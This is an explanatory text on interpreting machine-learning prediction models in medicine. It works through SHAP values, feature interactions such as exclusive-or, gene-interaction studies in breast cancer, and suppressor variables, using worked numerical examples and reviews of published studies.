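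*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports SHAP rankings from 100 bootstrap samples, which are random samples drawn with replacement from the 165 children in the training data. Five features, including C-reactive protein and respiratory distress, each ranked in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples. This stability makes it unlikely that a few unusual children determined the order, but biased scores can be just as repeatable. In González's linear models, the gene column kept its large SHAP share even after it no longer had any link to the outcome.

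## Features that predict only in combination with others

A feature can rank first in an accurate model fitted to plenty of data and still have no predictive value on its own. This happens when the same value of the feature raises risk in some patients and lowers it in others, depending on a second feature. A model with both features can tell these patients apart, but without the second feature, the increases and decreases cancel out.

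### Exclusive-or

In the simplest case, called exclusive-or, the outcome occurs when exactly one of two features is present, as in the earlier example. The table shows how many patients have the outcome in a hypothetical group of 100, with 25 patients for each combination of the two features.

| | B absent | B present | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
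| A present | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| All patients | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

As the totals show, any rule based on A alone or B alone is correct for 50% of patients. A more flexible one-feature model would not help, because each feature has only two values and the risk is the same for both.

Guyon and Elisseeff drew an example with two continuous measurements, in which four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square and diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same class. The two classes overlap completely on either measurement alone, but they are easy to separate using both, though not with a straight line.

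Some models cannot use such a pair. An additive regression gives each feature its own weight, so its predictions for the two cells on one diagonal must have the same sum as its predictions for the two cells on the other. The actual outcomes in the table sum to 0 on one diagonal and 2 on the other. The best additive model therefore predicts 0.5 for everybody and gives both features a weight of zero. A developer can fix this by adding the product of A and B as a third input, and Guyon and Elisseeff recommend such products to anyone who suspects that features depend on one another. However, the number of products grows quickly, and 79 features make 3,081 pairs.

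A decision tree can represent exclusive-or with two levels of splits, but the software may not find them. Splitting the 100 patients on A gives two groups that are both half cases, so the Gini impurity stays at 0.5 and falls to zero only after a second split, on B. Software that always takes the best available split will therefore choose almost any noise feature over A at the first step. If it does start with A, the impurity score attributes the whole reduction to B. Lundberg and colleagues found a related bias in an older method that assigns credit along a patient's path through the tree. When an outcome required several features at once, splits near the top received much less credit than those near the bottom, although all the features were equally necessary. SHAP values remove this bias by averaging over every order in which the features can be added.

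Exclusive-or also extends to larger groups of features. Suppose three independent features are each present in half of patients, and the outcome occurs when an odd number of them are present. No single feature or pair of features then predicts the outcome; only all three together do.

In *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe Madelon, an artificial dataset they built so that no feature would be informative by itself. Of its 500 features, 96% are "probes", random columns that carry no information about the class. The organizers gave competitors 2,000 training examples without telling them which columns were probes. The best-ranking groups on Madelon all used classifiers with Gaussian kernels, which compare examples on many features at once and can fit curved boundaries.

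The other four datasets in the competition came from mass spectrometry, text classification, drug discovery and digit recognition, with probes added. Several groups that ranked highly overall selected features by scoring each one separately, some using only a correlation coefficient, and Guyon and colleagues concluded that such simple filters are very effective. This suggests most of the useful features in those four datasets had some predictive value on their own, though four datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

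### A worked example with three features

Suppose that three independent features, s₁, s₂ and s₃, each take the value +1 in half of all patients and −1 in the other half, and that the true risk is

risk = 0.5 + 0.4s₁s₂ + 0.1s₃

The product s₁s₂ is +1 when the first two features agree and −1 when they differ. This gives four equally large groups of patients.

| s₁ and s₂ | s₃ | Risk | Prediction | Correct |
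|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | +1 | 1.0 | Outcome | 100% |
| Agree | −1 | 0.8 | Outcome | 80% |
| Differ | +1 | 0.2 | No outcome | 80% |
| Differ | −1 | 0.0 | No outcome | 100% |

A model that uses this formula and predicts the outcome whenever the risk is above 0.5 is correct for 90% of patients. Its AUC is 0.95.

Suppose a clinician knows only that a patient's s₁ is +1. Half of such patients have s₂ = +1 and an average risk of 0.9, and the other half have s₂ = −1 and an average risk of 0.1, so their overall risk is 0.5. The risk is also 0.5 when s₁ is −1, so knowing s₁ alone doesn't help predict the outcome. The same is true of s₂. s₃ does better alone, because the risk is 0.6 when it is +1 and 0.4 when it is −1, so predictions from it are correct for 60% of patients.

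Revealing s₁ before s₂ does not change the expected risk, because s₂ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Revealing s₁ after s₂ raises or lowers the expected risk by 0.4. SHAP averages these changes over all orders of revealing the features, and s₁ comes before s₂ in half of them, so the SHAP values of s₁ and s₂ are each 0.2 in size for every patient. Revealing s₃ always changes the expected risk by 0.1.

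Shuffling s₁ among the patients makes its agreement with s₂ random, and accuracy falls to 50%. Shuffling s₃ does not affect accuracy, because s₃ moves the risk only between 0.8 and 1.0 or between 0 and 0.2, never across the threshold of 0.5.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of the full model after shuffling the feature | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| AUC of the full model after shuffling the feature | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
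| Accuracy after removing the feature and refitting | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Standalone accuracy | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The two top-ranked features, s₁ and s₂, fail to predict on their own, while s₃, the only one that does, ranks last. The ranking is sound because the model uses the true formula, the features are independent, and SHAP, shuffling and refitting all put s₁ and s₂ first. Accuracy does understate the importance of s₃. Shuffling s₃ lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.90, but shuffling s₁ lowers it far more.

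The best choice of tests therefore depends on how many a clinic can run. If it can run only one, it should measure s₃, which would give the right prediction for 60% of patients. If it can run two, it should measure s₁ and s₂ instead, which together would be right for 90%. Forward selection, which adds features one at a time, would miss this pair. It would start with s₃ and stop at 60%, because adding either s₁ or s₂ brings no improvement. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes the least useful, so it would discard s₃ and keep the pair.

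### How the partner's frequency changes standalone accuracy

The first feature is at 50% only because s₂ is evenly balanced. Write q for the share of patients in whom s₂ is +1. The rule "predict the outcome when s₁ is +1" then has an accuracy of

0.5 + 0.4(2q − 1)

| Patients with s₂ = +1 | Accuracy of the rule using s₁ alone | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 90% |
| 45% | 46% | 90% |
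| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 55% | 54% | 90% |
| 70% | 66% | 90% |

In a hospital where s₂ is +1 in 70% of patients, s₁ would be a modest predictor. If that hospital passed on its rule for predicting from s₁ alone to a hospital where the figure is 30%, the rule would be wrong for two in three patients there. The biology is identical in both hospitals, and the full model works equally well. If each hospital calculated SHAP from its own patients, their importance charts would also match, with mean absolute SHAP of about 0.23 for s₁, 0.17 for s₂ and 0.10 for s₃. s₂ alone is 50% accurate in both hospitals, because its accuracy depends on the frequency of s₁, which is the same in both.

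A small change in the population can undo exact cancellation. Suppose that a gene variant raises the risk of a disease by 30 percentage points in smokers and lowers it by 10 points in non-smokers, and that smoking is independent of the variant. The two effects cancel only if exactly 25% of the population smokes. The variant predicts higher risk if more people smoke and lower risk if fewer do. Nothing in the biology would keep the share of smokers at 25%, so it would be a coincidence if the variant had no marginal association with the disease.

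Near-cancellation is much more plausible than exact cancellation, and the two look the same in a typical study. With 200 patients, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 50% is about 7 percentage points, so the 54% in the table is within the range expected from guessing.

Many interactions also involve no reversal. Nohara, Inoguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP*, give the example of potassium supplements and ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. They describe each as safe alone, but together the drugs can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level. Suppose 10% of patients take each drug, independently, and the risk of dangerously high potassium is 21% with both drugs and 1% otherwise. Patients on an ACE inhibitor then have an average risk of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%, compared with 1% for other patients. The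 ACE inhibitor does no harm by itself in this example, but it still has a marginal association with the outcome and a standalone AUC of 0.58.

When harm requires two features together, each usually has some predictive value alone, and the gap between a feature's rank and its standalone accuracy is smaller than in an exclusive-or relationship. For example, if half of the patients took potassium supplements, the average risk on an ACE inhibitor would be 11%, and ACE inhibitor use alone would have an AUC of 0.73. Using both drugs as predictors would raise the AUC only to 0.74.

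### Splitting a SHAP value into main effect and interactions

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP does not show whether a feature acts by itself or through others. Each SHAP value contains the feature's main effect plus half of its interaction with every partner, as Nohara and colleagues show for a function of three features in which x interacts with both y and z:

SHAP value of x = main effect of x + ½(interaction of x and y) + ½(interaction of x and z)

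SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree-based models, separate these parts for each patient. For features i and j, the calculation starts from the effect of revealing both minus the effects of revealing each separately:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

As before, v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The software takes a weighted average of Δᵢⱼ over all sets S that contain neither i nor j, and splits it equally between the two features. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its share of each interaction. The result is a square table for each patient, with main effects on the diagonal and interactions elsewhere.

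In the worked example with balanced features, Δ for s₁ and s₂ is 0.4s₁s₂ whether or not s₃ is known. Half of that, 0.2s₁s₂, is the entire SHAP value of s₁, so the main effect of s₁ is zero. The SHAP value of s₃ consists entirely of its main effect. When s₂ is +1 in 70% of patients, the main effect of s₁ becomes 0.16s₁, which matches the rise in its standalone accuracy from 50% to 66%. When s₂ is +1 in 30% of patients, the main effect of s₁ is −0.16s₁. A main effect calculated this way therefore depends on the patient population as well as the model.

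Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to a model of mortality in 14,407 Americans examined in a national health survey between 1971 and 1974. The model used 79 features, and 4,785 of the participants had recorded deaths before 1992. Many participants had a systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg, but it changed their predicted risk by different amounts. High blood pressure at a young age added more risk than high blood pressure late in life. On a plot of SHAP values against blood pressure, this interaction with age causes part of the vertical spread of points at each reading. Subtracting it removes that part of the spread and leaves the rest of blood pressure's effect.

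Age changes how much a high blood pressure reading matters in this model, but high pressure still raises predicted risk overall, so the effects at different ages cancel only partially at most. Blood pressure's standalone accuracy would also differ from its main effect because blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a reading partly reflects the patient's age.

The same analysis found an interaction between age and sex. Being male raised the predicted risk at every age, but most at about 60. A second model predicted kidney failure using data from 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease. In that model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was also high.

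Nohara and colleagues ranked main effects and interactions side by side. They followed 29,080 patients of Kyushu University Hospital in Japan, aged 20 to 69, for a median of 4.7 years, during which 315 developed colon cancer. A boosted decision tree model had a cross-validated AUC of 0.661, averaged over ten years of follow-up. The researchers measured the importance of each term by the standard deviation of its values across patients.

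| Term | Importance |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.763 |
| Bilirubin | 0.115 |
| Triglycerides | 0.097 |
| Triglycerides with age | 0.083 |
| Body mass index | 0.074 |
| Body mass index with age | 0.064 |
| Smoking | 0.061 |
| Sex | 0.054 |
| Bilirubin with age | 0.044 |
| Diabetes | 0.033 |

All three interactions in the top ten involve age, and in each, the other feature's main effect ranks above the interaction. None of the ten resembles s₁, whose importance comes entirely from an interaction. The largest interaction is about a ninth as strong as the main effect of age.

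For patients in their twenties, two effects of bilirubin did cancel out. Above 1.2 mg/dl, its main effect lowered the predicted risk, but its interaction with age raised the risk by about as much. In patients aged 30 and over, the predicted risk fell above that level. Nohara and colleagues concluded that high bilirubin helps prevent colon cancer, especially in older people. Their data cannot establish prevention, because nobody assigned patients their bilirubin levels. Colon cancer is also so rare in people in their twenties that the pattern in that group probably depends on very few cases.

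The colon cancer study used a variant of the method, the Shapley–Taylor index, because Nohara and colleagues think SHAP interaction values do not separate interactions clearly. The two methods differ when three features act only together. For example, if risk = 0.5 + 0.4s₁s₂s₃ with balanced features, and all three are +1 for a patient, each feature has a SHAP value of 0.4/3 = 0.133, although none has any effect alone. SHAP interaction values assign each feature 0.1 from each of its two pairs. That total of 0.2 exceeds the feature's SHAP value, so the method gives it a main effect of −0.067. The Shapley–Taylor index correctly gives a main effect of zero. When only pairs interact, as in the earlier example, the two methods agree on the main effects.

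An interaction value also does not show what kind of interaction it is. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two patients whose features are each high half the time. In the first, either of two features is sufficient for the outcome and both are high:

1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25

In the second, the outcome requires both features, but only the first is high:

0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

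The interaction is the same in both patients, but how well the first feature predicts on its own is very different. Knowing that it is high makes the outcome certain in the first patient but raises the expected risk only from 25% to 50% in the second.

Oh's alternative changes one feature at a time in two settings. The standalone effect is the average change in the model's output when a randomly chosen record receives the patient's value for that feature. The in-context effect is the average change when the patient keeps all other values and that feature's value comes from a random record. For a patient with s₁ and s₂ both at +1, the standalone effect of s₁ is 0 and its in-context effect is 0.4. The SHAP value of 0.2 is the average of the two. The method then labels the feature by how the context changes its effect, for instance as amplified, redundant or reversed.

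Oh found that 45% to 57% of pairs of feature values with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels in random forests trained on data about insurance charges, wine, house prices and bicycle rentals. In the insurance model, smoking had a large standalone effect on predicted charges, and its interaction part changed sign at a body mass index of 30. These results are more about how SHAP values behave than about clinical prediction. A large standalone effect does not prove that a feature predicts accurately alone, because this effect, like mean absolute SHAP, is calculated without outcome labels.

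If two features predict only as a pair, it may make more sense to score the pair. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, test all pairs of features for interactions, group the features that interact, and divide the prediction among the groups. In the worked example, s₁ and s₂ would form one group with a score of 0.4, and the group's accuracy without s₃ is 90%, so its rank and its standalone accuracy agree. The paper also shows the interactions behind the predicted survival of one hospital patient with COVID-19, which diabetes and hypertension lowered less because the patient was relatively young, at 55. A complete list of interactions soon becomes too long to read. In a bicycle-rental model, Xu and colleagues counted 751 non-zero terms behind a single prediction.

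### Gene combinations in breast cancer

Geneticists call an interaction between genes epistasis, and they have searched for it in very large samples. A well-known early claim came from Vanderbilt University in 2001. According to VUMC News, the university medical centre's news service, Jason Moore, Marylynn Ritchie and Lance Hahn compared 200 women with breast cancer and 200 women of similar age without it, looking at ten common gene variants that alter the levels of oestrogen by-products suspected of causing cancer. None of the ten showed any sign of increasing risk on its own, but women with four particular variants were significantly more likely to have breast cancer than women with three or fewer of them.

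The team used a method called multifactor dimensionality reduction. As *Mining Genome-Wide Genetic Markers* describes it, the software counts the cases and controls with each combination of genotypes for a set of variants. It labels a combination high-risk if the ratio of cases to controls exceeds a threshold and low-risk otherwise, which turns the combinations into a single feature with two values. The software measures how often this feature misclassifies people, repeats the procedure for every other set of variants in ten rounds of cross-validation, and keeps the set that has the lowest error and is selected in the most rounds. It would label the two mixed cells of the exclusive-or table high-risk and predict perfectly, so it can find combinations that screening variants one at a time would miss.

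The method can also find sets of variants that seem predictive only by chance. Ten variants make 210 sets of four. If each variant has three genotypes, one set has 3⁴ = 81 genotype combinations, so 400 women average about five per combination. Labelling each group of five by its majority is correct for about 69% of the women even when the variants are unrelated to the outcome. Cross-validation brings the accuracy of any one unrelated set back to about 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. But the software reports the best set, and the best of 210 independent, unrelated sets would reach about 57% by chance. Researchers can allow for this by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels, or by testing the best set in new patients.

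Researchers in Germany later examined 18 variants from the same hormone pathway in 688 women with breast cancer and 724 without. Multifactor dimensionality reduction first produced three apparently significant rules. All three involved at least ten years of hormone therapy, and two also involved gene variants. None remained significant when the researchers chose the rules in three-quarters of the women and tested them in the rest. Several other methods, including regression, support vector machines and a joint test of all the variants, found no significant association either. The study was not an exact replication, because its variants only partly overlapped with the original ten, but it did not support the idea that combinations in this pathway have strong hidden effects.

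*A large-scale assessment of two-way SNP interactions in breast cancer susceptibility* (2014) covered far more women and variants. The researchers combined data from 38 studies, with 46,450 women who had breast cancer and 42,461 who did not, and tested pairs among 70,917 SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms, positions where one letter of DNA commonly differs between people). They first tested all 5.4 million pairs of the 3,277 SNPs that had some evidence of an individual effect, but no pair passed the threshold of P < 10⁻⁸. They then screened all 2.5 billion possible pairs from the full set. A conventional correction for that many tests requires P < 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and no pair reached even 10⁻¹⁰. They concluded that there was little evidence of two-way interactions and that models of breast cancer risk may therefore be simpler.

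This is strong evidence against large pairwise interactions among the SNPs tested, but it does not rule out hidden combinations. The researchers had chosen most of the SNPs because earlier work suggested individual effects, so their selection would tend to miss variants that have no effect alone. They also tested only pairs, and four features can in principle act together without any pair of them showing an effect. The effects of such a combination would have to cancel exactly in every smaller group of its features, and a change in the frequency of one variant would usually reveal it.

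Interactions between genes and other risk factors have also been hard to find. *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants* tested 12 SNPs against body mass index and four measures of reproductive history in up to 26,349 women with invasive breast cancer and 32,208 without, and found no more interactions than chance would produce. *Candidate gene-environment interactions in breast cancer*, a review, describes a study of 10 risk factors and 12 SNPs in which the strongest result was an interaction between a SNP in the gene *CASP8* and alcohol, with an uncorrected P-value of 0.003. In 120 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one P-value that low about 30% of the time. A larger study, with 34,793 cases, found the same interaction and two others, but none of the three appeared in another consortium's study of 16,285 cases, which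 may have been too small to detect weak interactions.

Most of these tests looked for departures from multiplication, and whether two features interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the baseline risk of a disease is 1%, a gene variant doubles it to 2%, a habit triples it to 3%, and people with both have a risk of 6%. The effects multiply exactly, so a geneticist would report no interaction. A SHAP analysis of the predicted risk would show an interaction, because people with both would have a risk of only 4% if the effects added. SHAP software often analyzes the log-odds instead, and that analysis would show almost no interaction. An exclusive-or interaction appears on every scale that keeps risks in the same order, because each feature raises the risk when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present.

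## Features that improve a model by correcting other features

A model can use an exclusive-or feature only by including an interaction. A feature can also be useless alone but valuable in an additive regression, where it has the same effect for every patient. Suppose a laboratory value reflects both a disease and something irrelevant, such as a recent meal. A feature that measures only the meal does not predict the disease, but a model can use it as a suppressor, to subtract the meal's effect from the laboratory value.

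### Breakfast and a glucose test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against their doctor's instructions. Their glucose follows a simple formula:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The carbohydrate eaten at breakfast and the noise are normally distributed, with carbohydrate having a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise a standard deviation of 10. These numbers would be plausible for carbohydrate in grams and glucose in milligrams per decilitre.

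Patients with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts on average, so carbohydrate alone has an AUC of 0.5. Within each group, breakfast adds variation in glucose with a standard deviation of 0.4 × 25 = 10, and noise adds variation with a standard deviation of 10, so glucose has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. The group means differ by 40, or 2.83 standard deviations. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC is Φ(D/√2), where D is the distance between the means in standard deviations, so glucose alone has an AUC of Φ(2) = 0.977.

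A model with both features can calculate glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate, which removes the effect of breakfast completely. The remaining standard deviation is 10, so the groups differ by 4 standard deviations and the AUC rises to Φ(2.83) = 0.998. The share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from 2.3% to 0.2%.

From Martin and Haufe's parameters, the best possible model is

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7

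This is an ordinary logistic regression with no interaction term. The weight for carbohydrate is negative because a large breakfast can also explain a high glucose reading. If a doctor knows only that a patient's glucose is 135, the probability of diabetes is 37%. It rises to 91% if the patient ate 50 grams of carbohydrate and falls to 7% if the patient ate 80 grams.

Learning the breakfast's size before the glucose level doesn't change the probability of diabetes, but learning it afterwards raises the probability by 54 percentage points for the small breakfast and lowers it by 30 points for the large one. Martin and Haufe's Shapley values average the two orders, so carbohydrate receives half of each change, +0.27 and −0.15. On a SHAP plot, large breakfasts would therefore appear to protect against diabetes, although they have no effect on it in this example.

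Carbohydrate would also have a long bar on an importance chart, even though it has no predictive value of its own. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that, for a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. On the log-odds scale, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 6.2 for glucose, an excellent test, and 3.2 for carbohydrate, so carbohydrate's bar would be about half as long.

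The same process can make a real risk factor look protective. In a second invented example, Martin and Haufe made the risk of diabetes rise with body mass index, and made two blood sugar measurements rise with both diabetes and body mass index. High body mass index received negative Shapley values because two-thirds of the weight in the calculation goes to cases where at least one sugar measurement is already known. In those cases, a heavier patient's high reading may be due to body mass index rather than diabetes.

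Martin and Haufe found a similar pattern with data on eight proteins whose causal relations are largely known. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA, but its Shapley values for predicting PKA were mixed or negative. This example is closer to real biology, although the Shapley values come from data simulated with models fitted to the measurements.

### How much a second marker adds

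The gain from a second marker depends on how well it predicts alone and on its correlation with the first. Suppose both markers are normally distributed, with the same standard deviations and correlation r in patients with and without the outcome. The differences between the two groups' means, in standard deviations, are d₁ for the first marker and d₂ for the second.

To find what the second marker adds, we subtract the part of it that the first marker already predicts, which leaves x₂ − r × x₁. On this remainder, the groups differ by d₂ − r × d₁. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with the first marker within either group. The squared separations of uncorrelated normal markers add up, so

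D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r × d₁)² / (1 − r²)

and the AUC of the best combination is Φ(D/√2). In the glucose example, d₁ = 2.83, d₂ = 0 and r = 0.71, so D² = 8 + 8 = 16 and D = 4, as before.

The table applies the formula to a first marker with d₁ = 1, which has an AUC of 0.760 alone.

| Correlation within each group | AUC with a second marker that has d₂ = 0 (0.50 alone) | AUC with a second marker that has d₂ = 0.5 (0.64 alone) | AUC with a second marker that has d₂ = 1 (0.76 alone) |
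|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.921 |
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 0.793 | 0.760 | 0.793 |
| 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.785 | 0.772 |

When the correlation is 0.5, the marker with d₂ = 0.5 adds nothing, because it is higher in patients with the outcome by exactly the amount its correlation with the first marker would predict. The marker with d₂ = 0 adds 0.033 because its failure to rise with the first marker is informative. When the correlation is 0.8, the order of the three candidates reverses, and the marker that is useless alone is the best addition by a wide margin.

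A pure suppressor works equally well with a positive or a negative correlation, since the model can add or subtract it. For markers that are higher in sick patients, the sign matters. If r is negative, d₂ − r × d₁ cannot be zero, so the second marker must add something. If r is positive, the two terms partly cancel. Pinsky and Zhu (2011) reached this result in *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, after a study in which 27 additional markers barely improved on the ovarian cancer marker CA125, though many were good predictors alone. They conclude that a negatively correlated marker can always raise the AUC, even if it predicts little alone, whereas a positively correlated one is unlikely to raise it much. The bottom row of the table is an exception to the second conclusion, because a strong positive correlation helps a great deal when the marker has no predictive value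 of its own.

Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) also found, in *Impact of correlation on predictive ability of biomarkers*, that increasingly negative correlation improves the AUC. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017) extended that work in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, using simulated populations of 100,000 people. For two markers with separations of 0.5 and 1, the AUC was 0.770 when the correlation was 0.2 in both groups and 0.795 when it was −0.1, the same values the formula gives.

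Kundu and colleagues got the opposite result when they fixed the markers' weights in the risk formula instead of the group differences. With two risk factors that each multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 per standard deviation, the AUC rose from 0.639 at a correlation of −0.2 to 0.676 at 0.4. Positive correlation gives more people high or low values on both factors, so risk varies more from person to person. Negative correlation is therefore an advantage when comparing markers that perform equally well alone, as a researcher choosing from a list of candidates would.

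*Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* simulated new markers for a cardiovascular risk model based on 4,522 women and 3,969 men from the Framingham study. Markers that were positively correlated with the standard risk factors raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.024, uncorrelated ones by 0.003 to 0.051, and negatively correlated ones by 0.026 to 0.101. *Further insight into the incremental value of new markers* also reports that a new marker can improve a model much more when it is correlated with the existing predictors than when it is independent of them within each group.

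Large gains from pure suppressors are probably less common, because they require strong correlations. Kundu and colleagues simulated correlations of up to about 0.4, which they describe as typical of non-genetic predictors in biomedical research. At a correlation of 0.4, adding a marker with d₂ = 0 would raise the AUC in the table only from 0.760 to 0.780. Correlations of 0.8 are more plausible between measurements that share a source of error, such as several tests on the same blood sample.

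### A suppressor at the top of the ranking

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out exact importance scores for a model with one informative feature and one suppressor. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) The informative feature is the outcome, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The suppressor has standard deviation s₂ and a correlation of c with that noise. The best model gives the two features weights in the ratio

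1 : −c × s₁ / s₂

The suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large as the informative feature's, for example when c = 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂. This is partly due to the features' units. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives √(1 + s₁²) for the informative feature and at most s₁ for the suppressor. In this model, a suppressor's standardized coefficient or mean absolute SHAP value can therefore be nearly as large as that of the feature it corrects, but not larger.

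A suppressor can rank first if it corrects several features at once. Suppose, in a constructed example, that a laboratory measures three urine proteins on a logarithmic scale. Half of the patients have a kidney disease that raises each protein by 1. All three proteins also rise when the urine is more concentrated, which has nothing to do with the disease, and each has some noise of its own:

protein = disease + concentration + own noise

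Concentration and each protein's own noise are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A fourth test measures concentration exactly. The best model subtracts concentration from each protein and adds up the results:

log-odds = protein 1 + protein 2 + protein 3 − 3 × concentration − 1.5

| | Each protein | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −3 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.20 | 2.39 |
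| AUC of the full model | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| AUC after shuffling the feature | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUC after removing the feature and refitting | 0.841 | 0.730 |
| AUC of the feature alone | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Concentration ranks first on every importance score in the table, and its SHAP bar is twice as long as any other, but its standalone AUC is exactly 0.5. The ranking is correct for this model because losing the concentration measurement would worsen the predictions more than losing any one protein. If the clinic lost all three proteins, concentration would have nothing to correct and would predict no better than chance.

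The disease signal is split among three bars, while the whole correction appears in one. Adding more proteins would widen the gap. With ten proteins of the same kind, concentration would have a weight of −10 and a mean absolute SHAP of about 8, while each protein's mean absolute SHAP would stay at 1.20.

### When the correlation changes at another hospital

A suppressor helps only as long as it tracks the irrelevant variation in the other feature. For the earlier example of two markers with d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and a correlation of 0.8, the best score is x₁ − 0.8 × x₂, which has an AUC of 0.881. If the developers keep these weights and install the model in hospitals where each marker has the same distribution but the correlation r between the markers is lower, the variance of the score within each group is 1 + 0.64 − 1.6 × r.

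| Correlation at the new hospital | AUC with the original weights | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.6 | 0.804 | 0.812 |
| 0.4 | 0.760 | 0.780 |
| 0.3 | 0.744 | 0.771 |
| 0 | 0.710 | 0.760 |

At a correlation of 0.4, half the original value, the second marker no longer helps. At 0.3, the model's AUC is 0.744, below the 0.760 that the first marker reaches alone, because subtracting the second marker adds more noise than it removes. Refitting the model at the new hospital would raise the AUC to 0.771.

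A chart of marginal SHAP values would not show the problem. For a linear model, these values depend only on the weights and on the distribution of each feature separately, which are the same at both hospitals. The second marker would therefore have the same bar at both, although it improves predictions at one and makes them worse at the other. Permutation importance would reveal the problem if the affected hospital calculated it from its own patients' outcomes.

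The glucose model shows that losing a suppressor isn't always harmful. If a hospital's breakfast records had no relation to what patients ate, the model would still subtract them, and its AUC would fall from 0.998 to 0.949, below the 0.977 for glucose alone. But if every patient fasted and the hospital recorded zero carbohydrate, there would be no breakfast effect to remove from glucose, and the AUC would remain 0.998. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, which don't necessarily perform worse on images that lack the suppressor.

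In the simulations by Kundu and colleagues, changing only the correlation between the two markers had much smaller effects. A model developed in a population where the correlation was 0.2 had an AUC of 0.790 in one where it was −0.1. That was only 0.005 below the best model for the new population and above the model's original AUC of 0.770. Both markers predicted disease alone and the correlations were weak, so the model did not depend on one marker precisely correcting the other. Kundu and colleagues also note that prediction studies rarely report correlations among predictors, so a hospital that wants to adopt a published model usually cannot check whether the correlations in its own patients are similar.

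### Should an importance score include suppressors?

Researchers disagree about whether an importance score should give a suppressor any credit at all. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that it should not, at least for most of the purposes for which people use such scores. They propose that a method should satisfy the statistical association property, which requires that

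if a feature has non-zero importance, it is statistically associated with the outcome

The association here is marginal, so carbohydrate would have to score zero in the glucose example. The property is a minimum requirement and does not determine how large an associated feature's score should be.

Most popular methods fail this requirement. Haufe and colleagues list eleven that do, including permutation importance, marginal and conditional SHAP, and integrated gradients. The table shows the results some of them would give for carbohydrate in the glucose model, calculated from the formula for the log-odds.

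| Method | What it does | Result for carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | measures how fast the output changes with the feature | −0.16 per gram |
| LIME | fits a simple model to the outputs around one patient | a negative weight, roughly in proportion to the gradient |
| Partial dependence plot | averages the output at each value of the feature, with the other features drawn from all patients | a line that falls by 0.16 per gram |
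| Marginal SHAP | averages the feature's contribution over all orders | −0.16 × (grams − 60) |
| Permutation importance | shuffles the feature among patients | the AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.949 |
| Counterfactual explanation | looks for a small change in the inputs that would reverse the prediction | a larger breakfast, together with lower glucose |

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested many of these methods on synthetic images in which they knew which pixels were associated with the class. Most methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from suppressors. The researchers built the images to contain suppressors, so the test shows that the methods can fail this way, but not how often they do with clinical data.

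Haufe and colleagues support the requirement by examining how people use explanations. A doctor who sees breakfast near the top of a diabetes model's chart may reject a very accurate model because the explanation looks absurd. A researcher looking for new risk factors in the chart may spend money studying something unrelated to the disease. Neither would learn from the score that the model uses breakfast only as a correction. The ranking would also be stable, because the relation between breakfast and glucose is the same in every sample. Repeating the analysis would therefore only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

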